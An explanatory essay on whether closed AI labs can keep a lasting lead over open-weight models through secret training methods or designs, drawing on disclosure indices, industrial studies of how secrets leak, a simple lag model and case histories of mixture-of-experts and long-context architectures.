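# Can secret training methods or model designs keep closed AI models ahead of open ones?

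## Open and closed models, what labs keep secret, and what a lasting gap would be

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. After training on a very large collection of writing and then on many practice tasks, it can answer questions, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access over the internet and keep the models on their own machines. Other companies let anyone download their models. Most of the leading companies that do this are Chinese.

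Language models began as scientific artefacts that researchers described in full, but this changed when they became products. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that information about commercial systems has grown scarce as their developers try to preserve a competitive advantage. People disagree about whether this secrecy can keep closed models ahead permanently or only for a few months at a time.

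### How developers make a model, and where a secret can sit

Developers first choose an architecture, the design of the network. A model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through layers of arithmetic that use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The designers decide how many layers there are, how each layer takes account of earlier text, and whether the model uses every weight for every token. Models often leave most of their weights unused for any one token. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, about 5%, for each token. A secret at this stage would be a design that gets more capability out of the same amount of arithmetic, or one that handles very long documents with little computation.

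Pre-training comes next and usually takes the most computing power. The weights start out random. At each point in the training text, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that actually follows, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the average of −log *p* smaller. This objective is publicly known, but a developer can hide nearly everything around it, including which texts go in, how engineers filter and mix them, how large each adjustment should be, and how to predict the results of a huge run from small trial runs. Knowing which ideas failed is also valuable, since a rival without that knowledge may spend money testing them again.

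A pre-trained model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Post-training covers everything that developers do to it afterwards. They show the model examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. This requires training environments. An environment might contain a software project with a fault in it, tools for editing and running the code, and a set of tests that the model cannot see. The model attempts the repair many times, writing out a reasoning trace as it works, and the training procedure uses the attempts that pass the tests to adjust the weights. The secrets here include the environments, the ways of scoring work that no automatic test can judge, and the order and overall length of the training. Post-training has grown in importance. *The 2025 Foundation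 Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift of focus from pre-training on internet text towards data that developers generate through methods such as reinforcement learning.

A commercial chat service may also surround the finished model with standing instructions, filters, web search and other components, and an outsider cannot tell which part of the system produced a given result. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, and it affects comparisons between open and closed models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the scores for two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks. Some of a closed model's lead could therefore come from engineering that has nothing to do with training.

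### Open-weight, open-source and closed

In the definition Michaelov and colleagues use, a closed model takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. The developer of an open-weight model provides the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. The developer can therefore keep the training methods secret but not the architecture, because nobody could run the weights without knowing the architecture. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, even if they can freely modify the weights.

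An open-source model comes with those as well. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build one such family, puts Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Hugging Face's SmolLM in this class. He counts the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as only open-weight in his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron falls in between, since NVIDIA releases much but not all of the training data. Full openness is rare among prominent models. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

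Developers of open-weight models don't share everything they know either. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 questions about disclosure, and three of the most influential open-weight developers (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 30. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40, calculated from the study's group averages. This is only a rough comparison of secrecy about training, because the scores also reflect such things as clear usage policies, and only three of the questions fall under training methods.

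In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release in the first week of November. The other well-known Chinese families are Zhipu's GLM, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. American open-weight models were weak until this autumn. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the start-up Reflection. Amazon (2026) then released Ergo on December 1, and it now leads the American open-weight models.

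Publishing a model's weights can help a lab reach more users than its own computers can serve. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that published weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could alone. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open still require a separate agreement from some businesses above a revenue threshold.

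### What closed labs publish and what they withhold

Closed labs publish benchmark scores and prices, and often long safety reports. The table shows usual practice, though some developers disclose more and others less.

| Can outsiders see it? | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Usually | Varies widely | Varies |
| Architecture and parameter count | No, or only in outline | Yes | Yes |
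| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full reasoning traces | Usually not | Yes, by running the model | Yes, by running the model |
| Training data | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Training environments and reinforcement learning recipe | No | Sometimes in part | Yes |
| Training code | No | Rarely | Yes |

Even the information that companies publish is incomplete. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to report evaluations of capability and risk but say too little about how they ran them. No company in the study adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A high score may therefore partly reflect training on similar questions, and outsiders have no good way to correct for this.

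Disclosure has also been shrinking, with the average score in the index falling from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from revised questions and the addition of companies that disclose little, but several developers did stop disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions that Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, even though that was an open-weight model, and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late.

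### Two measures of a gap and two senses of "lasting"

Lag and score gap are two measures of the distance between open and closed models. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given capability level and the first open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same date.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka compared models on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis builds for comparisons over time. By his count, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4 with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, so Kimi's lag was 64 days. On December 3, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368, so the score gap was 31 points.

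Such figures depend on small choices. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on October 23 that Moonshot was already selling access to the model, and counting from that date would cut the lag to 52 days. The gap in points also depends on the index, since each has its own scale. On another Artificial Analysis index, the same model scored 55 and the leader scored 58. If the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, gains *v* points a month and open models follow *L* months behind, the score gap is roughly *v* × *L*. Faster progress therefore widens the gap in points even when open teams catch up as quickly as before.

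A gap can last in two different ways. The first is an unreplicated advance, in which a closed lab finds a method and open teams never reach the same capability, whether by copying the method, reconstructing it from hints or discovering it themselves. This is a demanding condition because the method must stay secret and there must be no other route to the same result. If open teams reach the capability by a different method, the closed lab loses its lead even if its own method is still secret.

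The other is a standing lead, in which open teams replicate every advance, but closed labs have found a new one by the time they do. As a hypothetical example, if closed labs make one advance every three months and open teams need six months to replicate each, the closed labs are always two advances ahead, even though none of their secrets lasts longer than six months. In general, the lead is *r*/*d* advances, where *r* is the time needed to replicate an advance and *d* is the time between discoveries. This lead lasts only while closed labs keep making advances. If those in the example ran out of ideas, open teams would catch up within six months, whereas an advance that open teams hadn't replicated would keep benefiting closed labs without further work.

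A standing lead would appear in the data as a lag that stays near *r*, while an advance that open teams haven't replicated would appear as a lag that grows by a day every day on the tasks that depend on it. An overall index can obscure this growth, because strong results on other tasks make up for the missing ability. In the comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, but scored only 35.7 on a set of scientific tasks called Terminal-Bench Science, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9. A gap that large may reflect an advance that open teams lack, or it may just as well be gone by spring, and results from a single date aren't enough to tell which.

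### What else could explain a lead

Even a lead that lasted for years could come from computing power rather than secret methods. A model's capability depends on training compute and on compute efficiency, which is how much capability the developer gets from a given amount of compute. As a first approximation, the two multiply, so a lab with four times the compute and ordinary methods can match a lab with ordinary compute and methods four times as efficient. An outsider could not tell from benchmark scores which advantage a lab had. If the gap came from compute, publishing every method would do little to close it. In practice the two advantages are hard to separate, since researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

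Data is another possible source of a lasting gap. Developers license text from publishers, pay experts to write examples and learn from their users' conversations. Some of what they have is method, such as a clever way of filtering text, which one engineer can explain to another. Publisher contracts and the logs of a popular product are assets, which a rival cannot obtain just by learning about them. Training environments are partly both, because the idea behind one may be easy to copy while several thousand finished environments are not.

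A gap can also come from timing. If two equally able teams use the same methods and one starts three months earlier, the other will trail by three months until something changes, even though neither has a secret method. Release decisions have a similar effect. Meta announced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, a few days before it released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert takes to be a safety-tuned copy of an older Meta model. Meta had the same methods available for both, so the gap between them reflects what it chose to release and isn't evidence of what open-weight developers can build.

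Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes a closed lab's lead look smaller. It can give another developer's model some of the closed model's capability without revealing how the closed lab produced it. A short lag between closed and open models is therefore weak evidence that anyone has worked out the secret, and the lag might grow if closed labs found a way to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

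## Why technical secrets leak, and what could make one last

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities, but the method behind the model spreads in other ways. Employees change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. Researchers publish papers, and outsiders study the finished product. Rivals may also discover the same method independently, and they search with more confidence once they know that someone has succeeded. Economists and sociologists studied these routes in other industries long before language models existed.

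### How quickly secrets spread in other industries

In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year. If a project takes three years, rivals who learn of it after 15 months have 21 months' warning before the launch.

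A rival that knows how something works still needs time and money to build it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises a separate study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. Costs varied widely, and about half of the products cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much to imitate as to create. Even when successful products were patented, rivals copied 60% of them within four years.

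*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), a larger survey, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate ways of protecting an innovation on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Secrecy averaged 4.31 for new processes and 3.57 for new products. Lead time, meaning being first and staying ahead, scored higher on both, at 5.11 and 5.41. The managers probably rated secrecy higher for processes because a firm can keep a process inside its factory but has to sell its products to customers. In these terms a training method is a process and the model is the product, so a lab should find it easier to hide how it trains a model than to hide anything users can observe.

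Levin and colleagues also asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate a major new process that had no patent. The median answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries and less than a year in 22. Only four industries had a median answer that nobody could duplicate it in time to matter.

Secrecy looked stronger a decade later. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) analysed a 1994 survey in which 1,478 industrial research labs reported what share of their innovations each method had protected. Secrecy and lead time had each protected slightly more than half of product innovations, and secrecy ranked first for processes. Among the 33 industries covered by both surveys, secrecy ranked in the top two ways of protecting products in 24, up from none in the earlier survey. The two surveys used different scales, and Cohen and colleagues could not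 say what had caused the rise.

These results are evidence against the idea that secrets always fail. However, a manager can call a secret effective if it lasted long enough to make money, which might be only a year or two. If AI methods took even a year to leak, leaks could not explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of only 64 days. Either AI methods leak much faster than industrial ones did, or open teams mostly catch up by rediscovering methods, distilling closed models and finishing work they had already begun.

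### The routes by which a method spreads

Levin and colleagues asked the same managers how well different ways of learning about a rival's technology worked.

| Way of learning | Rating for processes | Rating for products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart (reverse engineering) | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
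| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Licensing and patents matter little for AI training methods, because a lab that wants to keep a method secret will avoid both. Hiring and conversation scored low on average, but when Levin and colleagues sorted industries by how firms learned about new processes, they found a large group of 43 in which both scored higher than any other route, with hiring at 5.1 and conversation at 4.8.

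AI researchers often change employers, moving both to and from the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral as an example of knowledge flowing to a lab with less computing power. It adds that researchers also move the other way. Pay is one reason, since junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

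A lot of know-how can spread through informal talk, even between direct competitors. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel firms, most of which ran minimills, plants that make steel from scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded process know-how, sometimes with rivals. An engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would help if the information was useful but not vital to his own company, and would expect a similar favour later. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free.

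One of these firms found a way to roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton for several years. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting. Its sales department was furious. The eleventh firm, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and believed this kept its know-how safe. It also said it had nothing to learn from the other firms, which some of them disputed.

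A similar trade happens in AI. In the notes to an episode of his podcast ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider says the top labs' "secret sauce" is diffusing into Substack newsletters, although he thinks some gap between closed and open models will probably always remain. If AI researchers follow the steel engineers' rule, small tricks will spread easily and the most valuable ones will spread last. But rivals also try hardest to get the valuable ones. Mansfield's *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* cites the economist R.C.O. Matthews, who thought competitors imitate major innovations faster than minor ones. Data on about 20 innovations fitted a related claim, that innovators capture a smaller share of the total benefit from important innovations.

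#### What papers leave out

A published paper can contain much less of a method than it appears to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it classified for two years. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and at the North American laboratories that had shared the technique.

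Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or people who moved between laboratories. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never what a competitor would need.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained one reason for the failures. The circuit diagram showed a wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode but didn't show that the wire had to be short. People who worked from the diagram left the heavy capacitor on the bench, so the wire was long and had too much inductance (a resistance to sudden changes in current) for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

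Deliberate secrecy was only part of the problem, because the inventors did not fully understand the laser themselves. One British laboratory failed to machine its electrodes to the precise mathematical curve it had been given, while an American laboratory made a laser that worked well using pieces of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

Know-how of this kind, which sociologists call tacit knowledge, can stay in one place for a long time. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes how a group in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal kept vibrating. Western scientists did not repeat the result for about twenty years, partly because they lacked the Russians' know-how. The crystal hung from a thread that needed a little grease, and an editorial in Nature explains that one of the Russians sometimes greased it by running it across his nose or behind his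 ear.

Language models differ from lasers because much of the method is written down as code. A copy of a lab's training code would include many details that a paper leaves out, and it would work the same way on similar machines elsewhere. It wouldn't show why the engineers chose its settings, what else they had tried, or how they knew a training run was going wrong. A rival would still need experienced people for that, but it could hire them from several labs.

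#### Clues, rediscovery and knowing that something is possible

Users of a closed model can observe its speed, price and answers. Epoch AI, for example, uses the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models to infer that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. A model's training recipe is harder to infer than its size, because many recipes could produce the same behaviour, and closed labs usually hide the full reasoning traces that would narrow the possibilities.

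Managers in the survey gave independent research the highest ratings. Secrecy does least to block this route because rivals don't need any information from the innovator. With the TEA laser, for example, a British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, although the simpler version seems not to have occurred to them. Labs that work on the same problem with similar tools often find similar answers, and AI developers share a great deal of published background knowledge.

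Rediscovery becomes easier when people know that an answer exists. The Canadian inventors had gone ahead despite being told that their principle could not possibly work. Most British scientists learned that it did work from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The note gave no useful instructions, but it showed that the effort was worth making, and within eighteen months Collins found seven British laboratories working on the laser.

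Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched. It cites reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as cases where rivals followed quickly on limited information. A company can hardly avoid helping rivals this way, because it has to tell customers what its model can do. Rivals can also learn from its benchmark scores which problems now have a solution.

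### When a secret could last

A secret is more likely to last if it leaves no clue in the product. A new way of filtering training data might make a model slightly better at everything, so users would notice the model was good but couldn't tell what had improved it. A new ability, such as handling much longer documents, is more exposed because everyone can see what to look for. Staff who leave can still take a secret with them, so the method would also have to be hard for one person to remember, perhaps because it consists of hundreds of small choices made by different teams. Levin and colleagues similarly found that guided missiles and some industrial machinery were very expensive to duplicate even though patents protected them poorly, and attributed this to the products' complexity.

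Rivals may also gain little from a leaked method if using it requires a scarce input. For about one in seven products in Mansfield's study, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had better know-how from years of work on related products. In AI the scarce input may be computing power. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the transformer (the architecture behind modern language models), give larger efficiency gains as training compute grows. A small lab could know everything about such a method and still get less from it than a large one. The large lab would then keep its lead because of its computing power, even after the method leaked.

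Some secrets help a lab discover more secrets. Suppose a lab finds a way to predict from small, cheap experiments which ideas will work in a full training run. It can then test more ideas each month, and it will have several newer methods by the time rivals learn this one. AI systems that speed up AI research would be the most powerful example. This kind of advantage keeps a lab ahead even though each secret leaks, which fits the managers' high rating for lead time.

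Finally, a lab might never deploy the method or the model that depends on it. Outsiders then have no product to examine or distil, and they may not know that anything new is possible. While the Canadian laboratory kept its laser classified, it did not have many imitators. But a model that nobody can buy earns no subscription revenue, the lab's own staff could still leak the work, and other labs could make the same discovery. The lab could still benefit from the model by using it for its own research or selling it to a few selected customers, though each customer is another possible source of leaks.

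Each of these conditions blocks only some of the routes. A departing employee could still share a method that left no clues, and a rival could discover the same method even if the lab never deployed a model that used it. The secret most likely to last would combine several conditions. It might be a complicated method that only a few people understand as a whole, that needs enormous computing power to test, and that the lab uses only internally.

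### A simple model of the lag

A simple mathematical model helps show how much has to leak for open teams to stay close. Its numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose closed and open labs start level, and the frontier then gains *v* points a month on some index. Open teams copy a share *s* of each advance, and each copy takes them *d* months.

After *t* months the frontier has gained *vt* points. Open teams have copied only the advances that are at least *d* months old, so they have gained *sv*(*t* − *d*). The lag *L* is how far back in time one must go to find the frontier at the open teams' current level, which means that *v*(*t* − *L*) = *sv*(*t* − *d*). Solving this gives

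*L* = (1 − *s*)*t* + *sd*

for any time after the first *d* months. The score gap is *v* × *L*.

If open teams eventually copy everything, *s* is 1 and the lag equals *d*. With *v* = 2 and *d* = 4, the lag stays at 4 months and the score gap at 8 points. If 5% of each advance stays secret permanently, the lag grows by 0.05 months every month. The table shows the results after three years.

| Assumptions | Lag after 3 years | Score gap after 3 years |
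|---|---|---|
| Everything copied after 4 months (*v* = 2, *s* = 1) | 4.0 months | 8.0 points |
| The same, but the frontier moves twice as fast (*v* = 4) | 4.0 months | 16.0 points |
| Everything copied, but after 6 months (*v* = 2, *d* = 6) | 6.0 months | 12.0 points |
| 95% copied after 4 months (*v* = 2, *s* = 0.95) | 5.6 months | 11.2 points |
| 80% copied after 4 months (*v* = 2, *s* = 0.8) | 10.4 months | 20.8 points |

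The second row shows why a widening gap in points is not by itself evidence that secrets have become safer.

A small permanent secret would also be very hard to detect early on. With *s* = 0.95, the lag after one year is 4.4 months instead of 4, a difference of about 12 days. The choice of release date for Kimi K3.1 Pro changes its lag by just as much. Even after three years, the lag is almost the same as if open teams had copied everything but taken six months each time. After ten years, it would be 9.8 months with the permanent secret and still 6 with the slower copying.

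The model leaves out anything that open teams discover for themselves. If their own discoveries add *u* points a month, the lag stops growing when *u* equals (1 − *s*)*v*. With 95% copying and a frontier that gains 2 points a month, *u* needs to be only 0.1 points a month, so open teams could make up for a small permanent secret with a modest amount of original work. This works only if closed labs don't copy those discoveries. If they copy them at once, both sides gain *u* and the score gap again grows by 0.1 points a month.

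It also assumes that open teams can copy advances as fast as closed labs make them. If open teams can copy at most 3 points of progress a month and the frontier speeds up to 4 points a month, they copy only three quarters of the progress. Their lag then grows by about a week every month, even though they could copy any single method. A secret that speeds up discovery could therefore give closed labs a growing lead.

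### Does copying help followers more than leaders?

Copying can keep a lag from growing without closing it. Epoch AI argued in an April 2026 essay that copying narrows the gap only if it helps labs with little computing power more than it helps labs with a lot. If one lab has ten times the computing power of another and a new method doubles the efficiency of both, the first lab is still ahead by a factor of ten.

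Epoch AI doubts that copying is one-sided enough to make up for a tenfold difference. Closed labs can read open teams' papers and study their weights, but open teams get neither from closed labs. Copying also takes time, because a follower that understood a new method on the day a closed model came out might still need three months to train a model with it, and the closed lab would keep improving in the meantime.

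A good reply to this argument is that leaders also pay for the failed experiments. If a lab tests ten ideas at equal cost and only one works, a follower who learns which one worked can get the same method for a tenth of the research cost. The leader gets no similar saving by copying a lab that is behind it. Epoch AI accepts that copying could save followers a lot of money on research, but points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying removed most of the need for experiments, one would expect the opposite.

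That evidence is weaker than it looks. A follower that avoids a leader's failures may use the money it saves to test its own ideas, which would keep its experiment budget high. Copying may also require some of the experiments, since a team that knows the general idea still has to find the details that make it work, as the laser builders did. A better test would compare how much experimental compute a leader and a follower each need for the same improvement, which can't be calculated from the share of a company's budget that goes to experiments.

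Older industrial studies suggest that imitators save a limited part of the innovator's cost. Mansfield found that they saved about a third on average. Levin and colleagues surveyed 127 industries, and in 104 of them the median estimate for duplicating a major unpatented process was between 51% and 100% of the innovator's research cost. Savings of that size would not offset a tenfold difference in resources. These figures may understate the savings in AI, though, because they compare the costs of individual innovations and may leave out projects that the innovator abandoned.

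Avoiding other people's failures is therefore a one-sided benefit of the kind Epoch AI asks for, and it could let a poorer lab follow closely for much less money. The benefit shrinks as the follower catches up, because a lab at the frontier has nobody ahead to learn from and must pay for its own failed experiments.

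## Case histories of model architecture

The history of model architecture helps test these arguments, because open-weight developers can't hide their designs and their papers usually credit the ideas they borrowed. OpenAI was probably the first to build a leading product on a mixture of experts, and Google led on very long inputs. Chinese open-weight developers made and published many of the recent advances in reducing the compute that attention needs.

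### Mixture of experts

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens to each token's representation. Feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large network in a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token.

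Suppose *x* is the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer. The router holds a list *e*ᵢ of the same length for every expert *i* and computes a score from the product *x*·*e*ᵢ. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer's output is

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, *g*ᵢ is its rescaled score, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 256 of these experts in most layers. It sends each token to eight of them and to one shared expert that processes everything. As a result, it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about eighteen times as much arithmetic. The design doesn't save memory, since the computer still has to hold every expert.

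The main difficulty is getting the model to use all its experts. If the router favours a few of them early in training, those few improve fastest and receive even more tokens, while the rest learn little. Google's early designs added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but this penalty competes with the goal of predicting text well. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on an adjustable bonus for each expert, which rises when the expert gets too few tokens and falls when it gets too many. DeepSeek kept this method for its next main model, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

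Google researchers published a working mixture-of-experts layer in January 2017. Their Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, and Google later released its weights. The basic method was public about six years before OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, including its size, from the GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

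The claim that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts comes from rumours in the summer of 2023, which OpenAI has never confirmed. In the most detailed version, GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of which processed each token. In March 2024, NVIDIA presented speed figures for a model it called GPT-MoE, also with 1.8 trillion parameters. This fits the rumour but doesn't prove it. If the rumour is false, open teams had no secret mixture of experts to copy from GPT-4.

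The French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, on December 8, 2023, nine months after GPT-4. The rumour about GPT-4's design may have encouraged Mistral, but the company had little need of it. Google's papers on mixture-of-experts models were public, and two of Mistral's researchers, including its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had worked on a 2022 DeepMind paper about how these models improve with size. They brought experience from a closed lab, but most of what they knew about the design had already been published.

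| Model | Date | Total parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (rumour only) | March 2023 | 1,800 | 280 | 16% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | First half of 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |

Mixtral had the general design rumoured for GPT-4, a mixture of experts, but was much less capable, with scores close to those of the older GPT-3.5. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B became the first open-weight model to come close to GPT-4 across a wide range of tests. Meta wanted stable training, so it chose a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token, rather than a mixture of experts, and trained it with a lot of computing power. Even if OpenAI had a secret improvement to mixture of experts, it kept GPT-4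 ahead of open models for no more than sixteen months.

Open-weight developers later adopted mixture of experts, mostly in the form that DeepSeek published in January 2024, which uses many small experts instead of a few large ones. Raschka (2025) wrote in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that open-weight models had more or less converged on mixture of experts by the end of that year. Moonshot's report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its scale as Kimi K2 did, but this figure includes gains from better data and training recipes, so the architecture's share is unclear.

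### Very long inputs

The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on February 15, 2024, with a window of up to a million tokens, or roughly 700,000 English words. GPT-4 Turbo could take 128,000 tokens at the time. Google disclosed that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture-of-experts model, but not its size or how its attention mechanism processed so much text.

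Some of the necessary methods were already public. In October 2023, researchers at Berkeley published ring attention, which splits a long text among many chips and passes intermediate results between them in a ring. Two days before Google's announcement, members of the same group posted a paper on an open-weight model with a million-token window. The model had only 7 billion parameters. It could find a sentence hidden in a very long text but was far too weak to compete with Gemini on harder work.

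An advertised context window is poor evidence that a model can use all the text it accepts. In April 2025, Meta advertised a ten-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, although it had trained the model on inputs of no more than 256,000 tokens.

A better candidate for the first real match is MiniMax-Text-01, an open-weight model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in January 2025, eleven months after Gemini 1.5. MiniMax reported that the model beat Gemini 1.5 Pro at a million tokens on RULER, a test in which models must find and combine facts planted in long texts. Most of the model's layers used a form of attention that needs less computation and that researchers had already described publicly. But finding planted facts is easier than most real work with long documents, and MiniMax went back to ordinary attention for its M2 model that October, explaining that the more efficient kind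 had hurt complicated reasoning in larger models.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with inputs of up to a million tokens, though DeepSeek ran the comparison itself and the win is over only one closed model. Kimi K3 also has a million-token window. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose window grew from 128,000 tokens to a million in one generation, after its developers switched most of its attention to a kind that needs less computation.

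*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) objects that Moonshot supports K3's long window with benchmark scores rather than measurements of what the attention layers do. The scores matter more for a comparison with Gemini. But the objection is important for replication, because a team that copied K3's attention might not get the same results if those results came from something else, such as the training data.

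Depending on the standard, open-weight models matched Gemini's long window immediately, after eleven months or after more than two years. Secrecy probably explains little of the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic had plenty of money and secrets of their own, but they offered million-token windows later than MiniMax did, OpenAI with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and Anthropic in August 2025. A likely reason is that the computing power required grows quickly with the length of the text. Google builds its own chips, so its lead may have come from having more computing power. It could also have had a better design, which it has not described.

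### Cheaper attention

To process a new token, an attention layer computes a query *q* from it and compares this with a key *k*ⱼ for each earlier token *j*. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values *v*ⱼ, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query:

output = Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *a*ⱼ proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

where *d* is the number of entries in each key. The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and this store is called the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token. So does the number of comparisons for the next one, which means that a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons in total.

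Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token. If the model could accept a million tokens, the cache for one conversation would take up about 328 gigabytes, which is about four times the memory of an NVIDIA H100 chip.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention makes each cache entry smaller. The layer stores one short list of numbers per token and uses it to reconstruct the keys and values for all its parallel comparisons. The cache still has an entry for every token, and the layer still has to compare each new token with all of them.

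DeepSeek's later sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons instead. A small component called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention uses only the tokens with the highest scores. The indexer still processes the whole text, but it needs much less computation per token than the main attention. Sparse attention alone doesn't shrink the cache, because a token that is irrelevant now may matter later.

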